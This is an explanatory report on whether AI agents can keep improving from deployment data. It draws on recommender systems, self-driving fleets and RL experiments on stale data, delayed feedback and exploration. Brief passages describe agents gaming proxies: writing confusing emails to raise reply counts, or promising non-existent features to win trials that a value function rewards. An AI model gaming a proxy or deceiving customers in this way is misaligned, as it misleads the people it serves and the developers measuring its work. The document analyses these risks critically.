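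A copy also ends when the check runs, so it can't show whether the customer ever came back to the shop. Xu and colleagues distinguish work that is finished on delivery from responsibilities that stay open through later approvals and events. A refund is mostly finished on delivery, but managing a supplier for a year is an open responsibility, and a developer would have to simulate the year to copy it.

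Failures that nobody notices never reach the pipeline. If the employee had missed the second refund, the session would have looked like a success. Suppose 8% of sessions fail, but users notice the failure in only 5% of sessions. Training on the visible failures might cut them to 1% of sessions and leave the hidden 3% untouched. Complaints would then fall by 80%, but total failures would fall only by half, from 8% to 4%.

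### Is this a new scaling axis?

So far, turning logged failures into training environments looks more like a better supply of tasks for fixed RL runs than a new scaling axis. The developer still trains on its own compute, so the compute crossover limits this training like any other RL. But the rebuilt failures could ease the shortage of good tasks.

Some evidence suggests that adding more tasks keeps helping. Wang and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3.5 model on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks. The largest set led to the best score, with no sign of levelling off during the run. However, these tasks didn't come from users' sessions, so the result also suggests that a developer could get much of the benefit without logs.

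Li and colleagues argue that logs are a limitation because they confine training to whatever users happen to do. This seems to undervalue logs, which record the work the model needs to be good at, including requests that nobody at the developer would have thought to specify.

A developer with enough traffic could test this directly by training one copy of a model on environments rebuilt from logged failures and another on the same number of generated environments, using equal compute, and comparing the two on later customers' work. Repeating the test with 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 environments would show whether any advantage from the logs grows as the model is used more. If there were no advantage at any size, the developer could skip rebuilding sessions and use the logs only to decide which tasks to generate.

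## What recommender systems and self-driving fleets show

Recommender systems, which choose the adverts, videos and products people see online, have trained for years on what users click and watch. Makers of self-driving cars have done the same with recordings from the road. Both provide evidence on whether a system keeps improving the more people use it.

A system that keeps training can beat a frozen copy of itself because it has newer information or because it has become better at its task in general. Suppose a video site freezes one copy of its model in January and updates another every day. By June, the updated copy does better partly because it knows about June's videos, an advantage that would fade within months if the updates stopped. It may also have become better at judging what people like in general, an improvement it would keep and could build on. Deployment can be a scaling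 axis only if it produces this lasting kind of improvement.

### How quickly click predictions go stale

In *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), Facebook measured how the age and amount of training data affected its predictions of which adverts users would click. It had over 750 million daily users at the time. The researchers trained a model on one day's data and tested it on each of the following days. Its predictions got steadily worse, and training daily instead of weekly reduced the error by about 1%. More data also helped, but a model trained on a tenth of the data did only about 1% worse than one trained on all of it.

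Using ten times as much data helped about as much as retraining every day instead of every week. Better modelling helped more than either, since combining two standard methods (decision trees and logistic regression) beat each one alone by over 3%.

ByteDance later shortened the delay to minutes. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, describe a system that works as follows:

1. The software records the information behind each recommendation and, in a separate stream, what users do.
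2. A program called a joiner matches each action to the recommendation that led to it. Some people buy a product days after seeing it, so the joiner keeps unmatched records on disk.
3. A training program updates one copy of the model with each matched example.
4. About once a minute, the system sends the changes to the copy that serves users.

The last step is feasible because most of the model is a table with one vector (a list of numbers) for each user, video or product. The model takes up several terabytes, but only a small part of the table changes in any minute. If 100,000 vectors change, each with 1,024 numbers of four bytes, the update is about 400 megabytes. The rest of the model changes slowly, so ByteDance sends it once a day.

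Liu and colleagues tested how much frequent updates improve a model that predicts advert clicks, using a public dataset. They trained the model on five days of data, then updated it at different intervals with data from the next two days. They measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random clicked advert above a random ignored one. The AUC was about 79.4% without updates, 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates and 79.80% with half-hourly updates. Updating every five hours gave most of the improvement, and going from hourly to half-hourly updates added only 0.02 percentage points.

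In a week-long live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved AUC by 14% to 18% over ordinary batch training on each day. Liu and colleagues don't define that percentage, and it's hard to reconcile with the much smaller differences in the other test. The advantage hardly changed between the first day (14.4%) and the seventh (15.2%), which is more informative than its size. One would expect a steady advantage if it came from fresher data, because batch training gets the same data a little later.

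The system also deletes the vectors of users and items that have been inactive for a while, since they rarely improve its predictions. It can stay up to date without storing more information each year, like the delivery robot that replaces its information about old streets with information about new ones.

### How YouTube corrects for its own past choices

A log of users' reactions is lopsided because people can react only to what the system showed them. Suppose YouTube's old model showed a cooking video on 90 visits and a physics video on 10. Viewers watched the cooking video for 2 minutes on average and the physics video for 6. The log contains 180 minutes of cooking and 60 of physics. A model that learned from those totals would favour the cooking video three to one, although viewers watched the physics video for three times as long on average.

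Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, explain how YouTube dealt with this. Their model picks promising videos from a catalogue of millions, and it learns with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. YouTube collected new data only every several hours and also used logs from its other recommenders, so much of the data was off-policy. The remedy, called off-policy correction, gives each logged example a weight:

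gradient ≈ average of [ (π(*a* | *s*) / β(*a* | *s*)) × *R* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) ]

Here *s* summarizes what the user has watched, *a* is the video the system showed her, and *R* is the reward from what she did over the next 4 to 10 hours. The new model would show that video with probability π, and the old system showed it with probability β. In the example, if the new model currently gives each video a 50% chance, the cooking examples get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and the physics examples get 0.5/0.1, or 5. The 180 minutes from the cooking examples then count as 100 and the 60 minutes from the physics examples as 300, so the physics video gets three times the credit.

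The weights can become too large. If the old system showed a video on one visit in 1,000 and the new model gives it a 50% chance, the weight is 500, so one viewer who fell asleep with the video running would count as 500 viewers. YouTube therefore capped the weight at about 20. When it tried a cap of about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%.

The formula is also an approximation, because it corrects only the choice of one video. An exact correction would also multiply in the ratios for all later choices, which makes extreme weights much more common. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) multiplies the ratios over several steps, but its recommender still learns only from old logs.

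YouTube changed the correction further because the standard version trains the model to find the single best video, while YouTube shows people a page of them. The "top-*K*" version multiplies each weight by *K*(1 − π)^(*K*−1), where π is the video's chance of being picked and *K* is roughly the number of videos on the page. With *K* at 16, the multiplier is about 14 for a video with a 1% chance and 0.6 for one with a 20% chance. The model stops promoting a video that will probably appear anyway and can promote other good ones.

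Chen and colleagues tested the changes on live users, one after another.

| Change | Compared with | Time spent watching | Videos watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking some videos at random and training on the results | Always picking the most probable videos | +0.07% | Not reported |
| Off-policy correction | No correction | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-*K* correction | Standard correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |

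*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the effects can't be added together, because each improved system became the baseline for the next test. On a service as big as YouTube, even a 0.85% increase is a lot of viewing. But the two corrections are one-time improvements in how the model uses its logs, and none of the tests shows whether the model would have kept improving with ten times as many users.

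### Finding new videos

A new video has no viewers, so a recommender is unlikely to show it, and it stays unwatched. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied this problem at Google in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, using a short-video platform with billions of users. Their system reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. Once a video received a set number of positive reactions, it was no longer eligible for those places and had to compete with the other videos.

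An ordinary A/B test can't measure the benefit, because both groups of users draw on the same videos, and a hit discovered in one group soon reaches the other. Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users saw only their own 5% of the catalogue. Over three months, the number of videos that got more than 10,000 positive reactions after losing their reserved places was 48% higher than in the comparison group. The number that got more than 10 million was 54% higher. The gap in early successes widened over time, because creators in the exploring group made more videos that people discovered.

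To find out whether viewers benefit, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the drop grew over time and was roughly proportional to the reduction in videos that people could discover. They infer that a bigger catalogue would satisfy more users. This is plausible, but they only tested shrinking the catalogue, and they acknowledge that the benefit of enlarging it could level off.

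This is the best evidence of an accumulating gain in a recommender. However, the gain is mostly in the stock of videos that have proved popular. The model may be no better at judging a video it hasn't seen before.

### Tesla's data engine

A recommender can afford to show someone a dull video, while a car can't try an unusual manoeuvre to see what happens. Carmakers therefore collect data on the road and train offline. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI team until 2022, described the company's "data engine" in several talks:

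1. A new model runs silently in customers' cars. In this "shadow mode" it makes predictions from the cameras but doesn't control anything.
2. The car saves a short clip when a trigger fires, for example because the driver intervenes, the model's prediction conflicts with what the driver does, or an object flickers in and out of view.
3. Engineers identify a weakness in the clips and ask the fleet for similar cases.
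4. People and software label the new clips.
5. Tesla retrains the model and sends it out in shadow mode again. When it does well enough, it takes over from the old one.

In one of Karpathy's examples, the model detected a bicycle on the back of a car as a separate vehicle. Tesla collected similar images from the fleet and labelled the car and bicycle in each as one object. In another example, the model had to predict when a car in the next lane would cut in. Nobody had to label those clips, because the next few seconds of each recording show whether the car cut in.

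Tesla's loop is much slower than ByteDance's but can still fix a known weakness fairly quickly. In 2021, Tesla wanted its cars to drive without radar, but the model had trouble when poor visibility hid the vehicle ahead. The fleet supplied 10,000 clips, which Tesla said its software labelled in a week, when labelling them by hand would have taken several months. The project used 221 kinds of trigger and seven rounds of shadow mode.

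These gains should accumulate, since a bicycle on a rack will look much the same next year. But Tesla hasn't published a curve that relates the size of its dataset to the safety of its cars. In 2016 it predicted that worldwide approval of self-driving would take about 6 billion miles of driving. By the end of 2025 it was reporting more miles than that driven with its Full Self-Driving software, and customers still had to supervise the car. Total mileage is evidently a poor guide to how close a system is to driving by itself.

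One reason is that a better model fails less often, as with agents' logged failures. After each tenfold drop in the failure rate, the fleet has to drive ten times as far to collect the same number of failures.

### Waymo's scaling study

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published the measurements that Tesla hasn't. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving, or 5.6 million miles, to train 84 models of different sizes. Each model used five seconds of traffic data to predict how the Waymo car and the road users around it would move over the next eleven seconds.

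The models improved predictably with computing power *C*. Their prediction error closely followed this curve:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *L*∞

The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, while *L*∞ is a floor that more compute doesn't lower. A curve with a floor fitted much better than one without. The floor might reflect how unpredictable traffic is. It might also come from the study, which repeated data, cut overlapping examples from the same drives and gave the models only a simplified description of each scene. If so, richer data would lower it.

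When compute grows tenfold, the best driving model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same compute, the best driving model was also about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model, so driving needs a lot of data relative to model size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is because most recordings show uneventful driving, such as going straight ahead. That would explain why Tesla saves particular clips instead of everything.

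Better prediction also led to better driving in a simulator. Models with more compute had fewer failures, meaning collisions or trips where the car made much more or much less progress than a human driver had. This measure favors human-like driving, so it couldn't show whether a model drove better than a human.

This is good evidence that driving models improve with more data and compute together. It isn't evidence of learning from deployment, because Waymo used only recordings of its safety drivers' driving and excluded every mile its software had driven. In a second experiment, which is more relevant to deployment, Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the other road users in the recordings and then tested them on the Waymo car. Ten miles of observing others improved the models as much as two to three miles of demonstrations. A driverless taxi records other road users as it works,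 so deployment could supply this kind of training data even if the taxi's own driving is of no use for training.

Waymo's fleet already drives plenty of miles. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports state regulator figures showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, a monthly record. The cars now drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger. Even if the average ride were only two miles long, they would have driven about 6 million miles that month, more than the study's entire dataset. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, reports that the fleet had about 4,000 cars in October. The plan for 20,000 comes from a Semafor report that cites unnamed sources. Five times as many cars would encounter rare events five times as often, which would only just offset a fivefold drop in the cars'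 failure rate.

These figures show that the business is growing, but not how much of the growth comes from learning on the road. Waymo could have grown as much through better sensors, maps and simulators, and companies also add cars and cities simply because they have raised the money.

### What doesn't carry over to general-purpose agents

Recommender systems make billions of small, similar decisions and usually get feedback within seconds, based on whether a user clicked. Cursor Tab likewise gets quick feedback on many small, similar decisions. An agent that spends three hours on a company's accounts gets feedback far less often, and each piece of feedback covers thousands of actions.

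Long jobs also make YouTube's correction much harder to use. A recommender needs one ratio for each video, but an exact correction for an agent's response multiplies the ratios of all its tokens. If the new model is 1% more likely than the old one to choose each of 1,000 tokens, the weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. A cap would discard nearly all of that correction. (A developer that runs its own model can at least record the exact probabilities, while YouTube had to estimate β because several systems had chosen the videos.) Cursor avoids most of the problem by releasing new versions often.

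Monolith can safely learn every minute partly because its table stores a separate vector for each user. New data about one user mostly changes that user's vector, with little effect on the others. A language model doesn't separate what it learns about each user in this way unless the developer adds notes or adapters.

Self-driving fleets have a different advantage in that all the cars do the same job, so a clip of a bicycle on a rack in Phoenix improves driving in San Francisco. Agents do many different jobs, so fewer lessons carry over from one job to another. The closest parallel is probably an agent with a narrow job and many similar customers, such as one that handles refunds for online shops.

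A developer would also learn less from running an agent in shadow mode than Tesla learns from running a driving model that way. When a silent driving model predicts that another car will cut in, the prediction doesn't affect what that car does, so the recording shows whether the prediction was right. But if a new version of an agent silently proposes to email the supplier while the current version edits the spreadsheet, the log shows only what happened after the edit, not what the supplier would have replied. The developer learns where the two versions disagree, but still has to find out which was right by asking a person, rebuilding the situation or letting the new version try.

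## How slow feedback limits learning

When a developer lets a new version of an agent try a job, it has to wait to find out how well the agent did. The wait between an action and the evidence of whether it was good is the feedback latency, and it sets a minimum length for each round of learning:

cycle time = feedback latency + training + checking + release

Dividing a year by the cycle time gives the number of dependent cycles per year, where each cycle builds on the result of the one before. The tasks in this table are illustrative.

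| Cycle time | Example | Dependent cycles a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | An autocomplete suggestion | 4,380 |
| 5 hours | A small software release | 1,752 |
| 2 weeks | A laboratory experiment on cells | 26 |
| 90 days | A sales campaign | 4 |

Composer's users usually respond within an hour, so Cursor presumably spends most of its five-hour cycle gathering data, training and checking. Faster computers could shorten those steps, but they would hardly help with the cell experiment, where eliminating all four hours of such work would add about a third of a cycle a year.

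More users give the developer more data in each feedback cycle, but they shorten the cycle only when the developer is waiting for enough data, as with autocomplete, and not when it is waiting for the outcome itself. With a hundred times as many users, the random error in an average result falls to a tenth, so the developer can make each update more accurate. But it still can't learn how customers will react to a version it hasn't built, just as a laboratory can grow a thousand cell cultures at once but has to see the results before it can design the follow-up.

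### Updating while waiting

A developer can keep updating its model while it waits for outcomes. It could release a version every five hours, trained on whatever outcomes have just come in, and make 1,752 releases a year. But if outcomes take two weeks, or 336 hours, to arrive, each one comes from a model about 67 versions old.

Suppose the latest outcomes show that customers buy more when a sales agent is slightly pushier, so an update makes it pushier. For the next two weeks, outcomes keep arriving from the older, gentler versions, and they still show that a pushier agent sells more. The developer could make the agent pushier 67 times before seeing what the first change did. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues say they train Composer on fresh data because old data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

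Smaller updates reduce this danger. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how much smaller they have to be. They used GRPO, a method that compares a group of attempts at one task, without correcting for the age of the data. When they doubled the number of updates between fresh batches of rollouts from 8 to 16, the largest stable step size in their tests halved. If that rule held for data 67 versions old, the 67 updates made during the wait would together move the model about as far as one full-sized update, so updating while waiting would gain the developer very little.

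It isn't always obvious at first that a step size is too large. In one run, a Llama model with 3 billion weights improved for a while and then collapsed after 320 updates. With a step size 20% smaller, the model was still stable after about 1,400 updates.

Developers can do better by correcting for the data's age, using the kind of weights that YouTube used for its old logs. As at YouTube, a few examples can end up with nearly all the weight. The effective sample size measures this:

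ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 100 rollouts all have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 100. If one has a weight of 10 and the other 99 each have a weight of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 4, so the update is nearly as noisy as one based on four rollouts.

In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the effective sample size reliably fell before training collapsed. With capped weights and data up to 10 updates old, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned competition mathematics for a while before its accuracy dropped sharply. To prevent this, they scaled each step in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size, so that a fall from 100 to 4 cuts the step to a fifth. They also changed the baseline they subtract from the rewards. With both changes, training was stable with data up to 128 updates old.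 But on longer tasks with tools, they allowed a lag of only two updates because such training is more fragile.

Other experiments also suggest that training needn't fail with a lag of 67 versions. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics and refreshed the version producing the rollouts only every 96 updates. Accuracy ended at 10–28% without a correction and 76–79% with one. When he refreshed it every 64 updates, even uncorrected training reached 74–78%. But the average rollout was only about 48 updates old in the first test and 32 in the second, and the runs lasted just 100 updates. Such comparisons are also easy to get wrong. In another setup, corrected training seemed to fail completely until Pan noticed that the software had reused the first batch of data for 33 updates.

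Zheng (2025), in *Prosperity before Collapse*, reports that training on data at least 256 updates old matched training on fresh data. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested data up to about 1,024 updates old. In their experiments, the usual limits on how much each token can count discarded too much of the old data, so accuracy levelled off early. With looser limits, the model learned quickly but then collapsed. They traced the collapse to failed attempts with openings that the current model would almost never produce. Once they dropped those attempts, their method did at least as well as standard training on four of five models.

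Old data still makes training less effective. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for every algorithm tested as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. All these experiments were also easier than deployment. They used mostly mathematics problems that a program could score at once, so only the model that wrote the answers was out of date. After two weeks of selling, prices and competitors may have changed too. If each release contains ten training updates, an outcome 67 versions old is 670 updates old.

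Early outcomes may also be unrepresentative. *DORA* (2026), which describes a training system that tolerates data up to three versions old, reports that rollouts one version old passed 55.6% of the time, compared with 58.9% for fresh ones. This was mainly because harder problems take longer to finish, not because old data is worse. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that discarding old rollouts can therefore bias training toward shorter, easier examples. In sales, small customers might decide in two days and large ones in two months. If a developer trained a model only on this week's outcomes, the model would mostly learn to sell to small customers. If the developer counted everyone who hadn't answered as a lost sale, the model would learn to avoid large ones.

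### Which decision was at fault?

Even when the outcome arrives, its cause may be unclear. If an agent runs a shop that fails after a year and 5,000 decisions, the failure might be due to a supplier it chose in March, a price it set in June or a new road that took away its customers. The credit assignment problem is working out how much each action contributed to the outcome. The group-comparison method gives every token in a rollout the same credit, so a polite email to a customer gets as much blame as choosing a bad supplier.

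With enough shops, these errors average out, but detecting a small effect takes many shops. Suppose choosing a better supplier raises a shop's chance of surviving the year from 50% to 51%. By the same calculation as for Cursor's A/B test, the developer would need about 39,000 shops with each supplier to detect the difference reliably.

*Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) distinguishes delayed feedback, which arrives some time after an action, from aggregate feedback, which gives only a total for many actions. A well-designed cell experiment has delayed feedback but little aggregation, because researchers can change one ingredient and nothing else. A sales campaign usually has both problems. A software release often has neither, since an error report may arrive within minutes and identify the line of code that failed.

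Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, tested how well current models cope with both problems. In their simulation, a model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 days. If it repeatedly sends restaurants less than they ordered, they gradually order less, and it loses two-thirds of their business if deliveries are 10% short for three weeks. When shelves are empty, the sales records also don't show what shoppers would have bought.

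Only 3 of the 16 models made more money than a simple fixed rule for buying stock. In the quarters where restaurants reacted to short deliveries, models connected the falling orders with their own earlier shortfalls in 21.4% of runs. They both made the connection and protected all the restaurants within three days in only 3.7% of runs. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed the falling orders to outside demand on day 33 and didn't start protecting customers until day 71.

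Slow feedback is less of a problem when a model can compare cases it has treated differently. In one run, Gemini 4 Argon protected two restaurants from day 2. On day 10 it found that their orders had held steady while orders at the other four had roughly halved, and it protected those four that morning. The comparison showed the effect of protection after eight days, and the total profit at the end of the quarter couldn't have shown it.

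*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes having a language model work out which actions led to a late result. The model reads what happened and writes an analysis. The method then checks how the analysis changes the probability of each action, and treats those that become less likely as the mistakes. This turns one late reward into a signal for every step, but it assumes that the model can identify the cause. The wholesaler results suggest that current models often don't identify it, and perhaps can't.

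### Early signs of a late outcome

A developer can avoid much of the wait by training on a proxy, an early measurement that predicts the outcome. If replies to a sales email arrive within two days, training on them gives the developer about 180 cycles a year instead of 4.

| Task | Early sign | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Software release | Tests pass and few users report crashes | A security hole that nobody finds for months |
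| Cell experiment | Cells look healthy on day 3 | They stop producing the protein by day 14 |
| Sales campaign | Customers reply to the email | They cancel when the discount ends |

The developer has to assume that the proxy will keep predicting the outcome after the model starts optimising for the proxy. Past data can't guarantee this. For example, customers who replied to emails may have been more likely to buy in the past, but an agent could get more replies by writing confusing emails that people have to ask about.

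Bansal and colleagues saw a proxy fail in their simulated business. When they trained a model on how well it restocked individual products each day, its daily scores rose but its 90-day profit fell. The daily score didn't account for delivery fees on small orders, stock ageing over several days, or all the products drawing on the same cash. A developer could check its proxy against the final outcome every quarter, but would then have only four chances a year to correct it.

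### Learning the value of being halfway there

A value function, which estimates future reward from the present situation, can serve as a learned proxy. The standard way to train it is temporal-difference learning. After each step, the system updates its estimate:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α [ *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*) ]

*V*(*s*) is the estimated value of the situation *s*, *s*′ is the next situation, and *r* is any reward received on the way. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The bracketed expression is the surprise, meaning how much better things look after the step than before.

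Suppose a customer goes from an enquiry to a demonstration, then to a free trial and then to a purchase, which earns a reward of 1. All the value estimates start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. After the first customer buys, only the trial gains value, because it came directly before the reward. With the next customer, the demonstration gains half as much value as the trial had.

| After this many customers have bought | Enquiry | Demonstration | Trial |
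|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

When a fourth customer moves from an enquiry to a demonstration, the agent's estimate of the chance of a sale rises from 0.125 to 0.5, a surprise of +0.375. The agent can learn from this before it knows whether the customer will buy. If some customers didn't buy, the estimates would instead settle around the share who did.

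This also helps with credit assignment, because each step gets credit for the change it causes. Silver and Sutton note that temporal-difference learning led to superhuman backgammon play, and that language model developers could do without value functions because they used human judges. They expect agents to need value functions again for long streams of experience whose final results aren't yet known.

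But the value function still has to learn from completed sales. A company that has completed thousands can estimate what a trial is worth, while someone starting an unusual business may have no comparable cases. The estimates are also reliable only if the description of each situation includes everything important. If the agent gets more customers to start trials by promising features that don't exist, the value function will keep rewarding it until the sales fail to appear. The delay therefore still limits how quickly the developer can correct the value function.

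### Simulators and smaller jobs

A simulator removes the wait for results and lets the developer replay work with one decision changed to see what difference it makes. Bansal and colleagues used theirs to replay weeks in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol wrote that it should order more of a product and then didn't. Placing those orders raised the value earned over the quarter by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

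They also used saved runs to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. They restored the business as it had been on a morning between days 60 and 85, had the model run it from there to the end of the quarter four times, and rewarded each continuation that made more money than the original run. After only four updates, they tested the model on a business it hadn't seen. It withdrew protection from customers once a quarter on average, compared with 5.8 times before training. Its average loss fell from $5,984 to $4,495, but the standard error of the difference was $1,133, so the financial gain could be due to chance.

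The model could learn about lost customers from the simulator only because the simulator's designers had included a rule for how restaurants react to short deliveries. For a real business, the developer often needs the slow feedback to discover that rule. A laboratory can simulate some chemistry, but customers are as hard to simulate as Cursor's programmers.

The remaining option is to break a long job into parts that someone can check quickly. A programmer can test each function separately, and a scientist can confirm that a sample is pure before using it in a two-week experiment. This works only if good parts make a good whole, which wasn't true of the trained wholesaler. It reliably protected its customers, which is easy to check, but it kept too little stock. As a result, it spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases to fill their orders, while GPT-6 Astra spent $4,190. Nearly 90%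 of the trained wholesaler's emergency spending went on purchases it could have avoided by accepting ordinary suppliers' offers in time.

### Do more capable models need fewer cycles?

Silver and Sutton didn't estimate how strong their "natural brake" on AI's self-improvement would be. Its strength depends heavily on how many cycles a model needs. With two-week cycles, a model that needs 50 cycles to learn a job takes nearly two years, while one that needs 5 takes ten weeks. With 90-day cycles, the first takes about twelve years and the second about fifteen months. Learning ten times as much from each result would therefore matter far more than faster training.

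Patel writes that models are clearly getting better at learning efficiently within a session as developers do more RL, citing the longer and harder tasks they can now complete. That's weak evidence, because a model could also complete a harder task by knowing more at the start.

The wholesaler results fit that second explanation slightly better. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon was protecting all its restaurant orders and GPT-6 Astra was protecting 93.5% of them. After that, none of the nine models studied in detail reliably increased its protection more in quarters when customers were leaving than in normal ones. However, the best models had little room left to improve, and they may have learned something in the first two weeks. Still, an agent that starts with good habits has less to learn from slow feedback, even if it's no better at learning from it.

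## Why live use allows little exploration

No matter how long developers wait for an outcome, they learn only about the action the agent took. To find out whether a different action would have worked better, the agent has to try it, even if it currently looks worse. Researchers call this exploration.

The standard illustration is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers and unknown odds. Suppose a support agent can answer a common complaint in two ways. Answer A has resolved 70 of 100 cases, and answer B has resolved 2 of 4. An agent that always picks the answer with the better record will never use B again, so it will never find out if B would resolve 80% of cases.

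Now suppose the agent has 10,000 more customers to serve and tries B on the first 200. If B resolves only 50% of cases, the agent resolves 200 × (0.7 − 0.5), or 40, fewer cases during the trial. If B resolves 80%, the agent can use it for everyone and resolve 10,000 × (0.8 − 0.7), or 1,000, more cases. If those are the only two possibilities, the trial is worthwhile as long as B has at least a 4% chance of being the better answer (40/1,040). With only 300 customers to serve, the possible gain falls to 30 cases, and B would need a 57% chance. A developer that pools experience from many users can therefore justify much more exploration than one small business can. But the customers in the trial risk getting a worse answer, mostly for the benefit of later customers.

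### Groups of attempts and single attempts

In the laboratory, a failed attempt costs only compute, and the developer can make many attempts from the same starting point. The usual method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the group comparison described earlier. The original version, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. *Part I* (2025), a study of RL techniques for reasoning models, gives the formula for the "advantage" of attempt *i*:

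*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 attempts out of 16 succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success counts as +1.73 and each failure as −0.58. If only one succeeds, it counts as +3.87, so a rare success on a hard task has a large effect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, treats this weighting as a bias toward questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

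The group gives the model a standard of comparison and also lets it explore. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the 16 attempts differ, and in one it may find an approach that it missed in the others. A developer can also have the model explore from the middle of a task. The method in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) returns the model to a chosen point in its reasoning, generates several continuations and compares only what came after that point.

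An agent gets only one attempt with a live user, because nobody can reset the situation after, for example, a customer has read the agent's email. In a group of one attempt, the reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so GRPO provides no learning signal.

Random variation also finds only actions that the model takes fairly often. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) argues that ordinary fine-tuning on an expert's commands can leave useful alternatives with very little probability, and proposes also training the model to predict the results of commands. If an alternative has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a group of 16 attempts has about a 0.16% chance of including it. A popular product might have 100,000 sessions in which the alternative was possible, so its agents would try it about ten times. But each try would be for a different user with a different problem, and no problem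 would be attempted twice.

### What can replace the group

The most developed substitute for a group of attempts is a value function, which estimates the chance of success. If the estimate for a refund task is 25%, a success counts as +0.75, the same as in a group where a quarter of the attempts succeeded.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. In each training batch, GRPO made 8 attempts at each of 16 tasks, while the paper's single-attempt method made one attempt at each of 128. The model's score on SWE-Bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, rose from 23.0% to 27.0% with GRPO and to 29.8% with single attempts. Z.ai used the single-attempt method to train its GLM-5.2 model.

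Hou and colleagues replaced the value function with a simpler baseline, the average of the last eight rewards on the same task. The model then scored 79.8% on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, compared with 97.3% with the value function and 80.4% before any RL. Such averages also need the same task to come up repeatedly, which rarely happens in live use. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) likewise keeps a running estimate for each prompt, though it also scales the results across the whole batch.

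Hou and colleagues then simulated live use with a writing task in which a judge model rewarded cute, then melodramatic, then classical prose. The model got one attempt per prompt. It adapted quickly after each change with the value function, but more slowly with an average of the last 128 rewards, because the average still reflected the old preference for a while.

However, a value function itself needs a lot of training. *Li²SAO* (2026) tested a version of the method without the large-scale preparation that Hou and colleagues used. Training on single attempts did far worse than GRPO at first. It eventually did better on agents' tasks, but GRPO remained better on reasoning problems. The paper proposes training with groups until the value function is reliable, then switching to single attempts. A developer could train with groups in the laboratory and switch to single attempts after release.

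Developers can also compare similar users. If 50 shops ask for the same kind of refund, and the agent checks the order history first at 25 of them, the difference in results is evidence about whether checking helps. But if the shops where it checked had tidier records, the records might explain the difference. Choosing the shops at random removes this bias, but because shops differ, the comparison needs many more shops than it would need replays. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) instead compares each reply with others in the same session. This keeps the user the same, but some of the user's questions may be much harder than others.

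The third option is hindsight, which Kleine Buening and colleagues used to learn from users' replies. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to the results of actions, such as what happens when an agent in a simulated house takes an apple from a cabinet.

A value function and hindsight can both help the model judge what it did, but neither shows what an untried action would have achieved. If the support agent always uses answer A, its value function will correctly settle at 70% but provide no information about B. A user's correction can sometimes fill this gap because it names an alternative, which is the advantage of the hints that Wang and colleagues extract from users' replies. A developer can also recover the group of attempts by moving exploration from live use back to the laboratory. This can be done by rebuilding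 the task as a copy or, as in *MIMESIS* (2026), by training a model to imitate users so that an agent can have the same conversation several times.

### What a failed trial costs

Cursor's autocomplete can show a doubtful suggestion because a programmer loses perhaps only two seconds if it is wrong. A thousand rejected suggestions waste about half an hour, spread over many people. But if an accounting agent tries a faster way to match invoices to suppliers and sends 2% of payments to the wrong company, a thousand trials produce 20 wrong payments. At €1,500 each, customers have €30,000 to recover, and some may not get their money back.

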